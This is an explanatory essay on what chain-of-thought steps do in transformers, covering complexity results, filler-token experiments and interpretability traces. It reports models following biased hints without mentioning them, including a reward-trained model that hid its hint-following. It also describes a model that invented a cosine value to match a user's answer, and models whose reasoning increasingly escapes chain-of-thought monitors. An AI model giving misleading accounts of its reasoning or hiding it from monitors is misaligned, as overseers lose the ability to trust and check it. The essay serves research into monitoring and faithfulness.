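The cup problem is hard because it takes many successive steps. A transformer runs its layers once for each token it outputs, and information can pass from one position to another only once per layer. A longer list of instructions gives the network more to process in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, it can start from that order the next time it runs its layers.

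Computer scientists describe what a single pass can do with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, where the circuits may grow wider for longer inputs (within a polynomial limit) and some components can take a majority vote over any number of signals. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add:

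| Number of written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most |
| Proportional to n | Every problem a finite-state machine can solve |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether one-way links connect one point to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

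A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed amount of memory. Someone who tracks the order of five cups does the job of such a machine, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders.

The row about one-way links applies directly to deductions like those of Maltoni and Ferrara's network, which had to find a path from A to E through five conditionals. A fixed network might handle five conditionals in one pass, but not arbitrarily long lists of them.

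In the proofs, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the transformer can find the machine's current place on the tape by adding up its earlier movements. With no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

The limits on what transformers can do without steps depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures about complexity classes. The results about what they can do with steps assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

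Prystawski and colleagues rely on a theory of rationality. They argue that steps help by bringing the model closer to 0.64, which is the right credence in a cancellation according to probability theory. Merrill and Sabharwal's theory is about computation and doesn't use the concepts of belief, evidence or truth. The limits it describes apply equally to a valid deduction, a fallacy of the same length and a game with cups. Someone who thinks we can explain models without theories of rationality could accept all of it, though they would still be using a formal theory.

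### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Neither theory implies that a model's written steps accurately explain why it gave its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether they do in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks and biased the prompts toward a particular answer, for example by making (A) the right answer to every solved example or by having the user suggest an answer.

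When the bias favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the bias. One question asked whether it was plausible that Wayne Rooney, a footballer, "shot from outside the eighteen". With an unbiased prompt, the model wrote that shooting from there was part of football and answered "plausible". When all the solved examples had the answer (A), which here meant "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football and answered "implausible".

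In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models. They asked the models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

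They also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought can leave out an important cause of the answer. They don't show that the written steps had no effect. In the Rooney example, the bias may have led the model to write the claim about American football, and the claim may then have led it to "implausible". If so, the claim helped produce the answer, but someone who read only the text would still be wrong about why the model gave it.

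### The stated method and the traced one

To compare a model's steps with its internal process, researchers have to look inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates that the sum is around 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. These two calculations resemble the narrow heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

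When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, and the model's training text probably contained many descriptions of it, but the researchers traced a different method. The model wrote this account after it had answered, so the example is evidence about how well models describe themselves, not about the steps they write on the way to an answer.

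In another example from the same work, the model did write out steps. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and added that they had got 4 themselves. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the answer was 4. The trace showed that the model had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer to find a number that would produce it. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

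The researchers also replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate. The model again wrote 0.8 and then 4, but this time the trace showed it working forwards, as its written steps suggested.

### Valid steps and actual causes

The two chains are the same after the first line, and in both, 4 follows logically from 0.8. But the model got 4 from 0.8 in only one of them. In the other, it worked backward from 4 to 0.8. We can therefore use logic to evaluate the text, but this doesn't explain how the model came to write it.

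A proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is valid even if the model guessed the theorem first and found the steps afterwards. Mathematicians often work this way too, and others don't count it against their proofs. So when we evaluate the steps, it doesn't matter whether they caused the answer.

Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached matters for predicting when the answer will change. Someone who trusted the text in the cosine example would have expected the model's answer to change if the number under the square root changed, but not if the user suggested a different answer. Both predictions would have been wrong, because the model was working backwards from the user's answer.

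A sceptic could go further and suggest that written steps usually contribute little to reaching the answer. This is plausible for the rain argument, which a model can answer in one pass. The model could reach "yes" immediately, but write out modus ponens before stating it because people like to see reasons.

### When the steps have to carry the computation

This can't be true of every problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers what a trained transformer can do if someone replaces its chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as meaningless filler. The model then has to get from the question to the answer in one pass. Its accuracy can't be higher than the best that any circuit of fixed depth could achieve, which He and colleagues call the ceiling of the task. Training can't raise this ceiling, because the limit is on what the network can compute,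 not on what it has learned.

For some tasks, the ceiling on accuracy is no better than guessing once the input is long enough. One such task is much like the game with the cups. The model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 possible ones, and has to say which single rearrangement has the same effect as the whole list. A guess is right one time in 60, or about 1.7% of the time.

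He and colleagues trained small four-layer networks to write down the running result after each rearrangement. These networks were always right, even for lists of 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

Without a chain, networks with two layers could track only about 8 rearrangements in the list, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Networks trained to write down only some of the running results did no better than guessing.

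The evidence from larger models is less clear. Qwen3-32B was right on 62% of lists of four rearrangements when it could reason in writing, and no Qwen3 model was right more than 3% of the time without doing so. This looks like the same effect, but the models did equally badly without written reasoning on an easier task that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which amounts to adding up hours on a 60-hour clock. So they may have failed because they hadn't learned a method that works in one pass, whether or not one exists.

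On two sets of competition mathematics problems and one broader set, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceiling on accuracy for these problems. A reasoning model may also do badly without a chain of thought simply because it rarely had to answer that way in training.

The order of reasoning steps matters while a model is writing them but hardly matters afterwards. When He and colleagues put the sentences of a finished chain of thought in random order, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points. When they shuffled the individual tokens, accuracy fell as far as when they erased the chain. Shuffling the sentences breaks the argument, since the lines no longer follow from the ones above them, but one sentence still states the answer, and the model only has to find it.

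Written steps can help a model reach the right answer without meaning what they appear to mean, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose a model tracking coloured cups always wrote "red" for the blue cup and "blue" for the red one, then switched them back in its final answer. The model would still work out the answer entirely through its steps, and the answer would be right, but a reader who took the words literally would find a mistake in nearly every line.

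The hint experiments and the ceiling theorem are compatible, because a chain can be necessary for the answer and still leave out why the model gave that answer rather than another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends reading models' steps to catch misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the method may stop working.

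### Reasoning without visible steps

Recent models solve more hard problems without any visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The institute measured each mathematics problem's difficulty by how long it would take a strong competition student. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes on this measure. The highest figure for any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

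In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models on a broader set of 43 benchmarks, including coding and general knowledge, without letting them write out any reasoning. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for tasks the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. Some of the questions test memory more than reasoning.

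Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to, but they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

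As models improve, a chain of thought before an answer becomes weaker evidence that the model needed it. If a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, the steps it does write might be the process that produced the answer, a tidied version of that process or a different method altogether. But for any fixed network, a long enough list of rearrangements will still be impossible to work through in one pass. The same is true of a long enough chain of conditionals, if the usual conjectures are right.

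When a model derives a conclusion from hundreds of conditionals and reads its earlier lines to write each new one, logic can explain how it reaches the conclusion as well as whether the text is valid. If the model adds "C" because it has already written "B" and the prompt contains "if B then C", then modus ponens describes how one line leads to the next, even if the network uses many separate heuristics within each pass. A researcher can test this by changing an earlier line and checking whether the later ones change as the rule requires.

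That check isn't enough by itself. In the cosine example, changing 0.8 to 0.7 would probably have led the model to write 3.5 and then 3, as if it were reasoning forwards. The researcher would also have to change the user's 4 to find out where the 0.8 came from.
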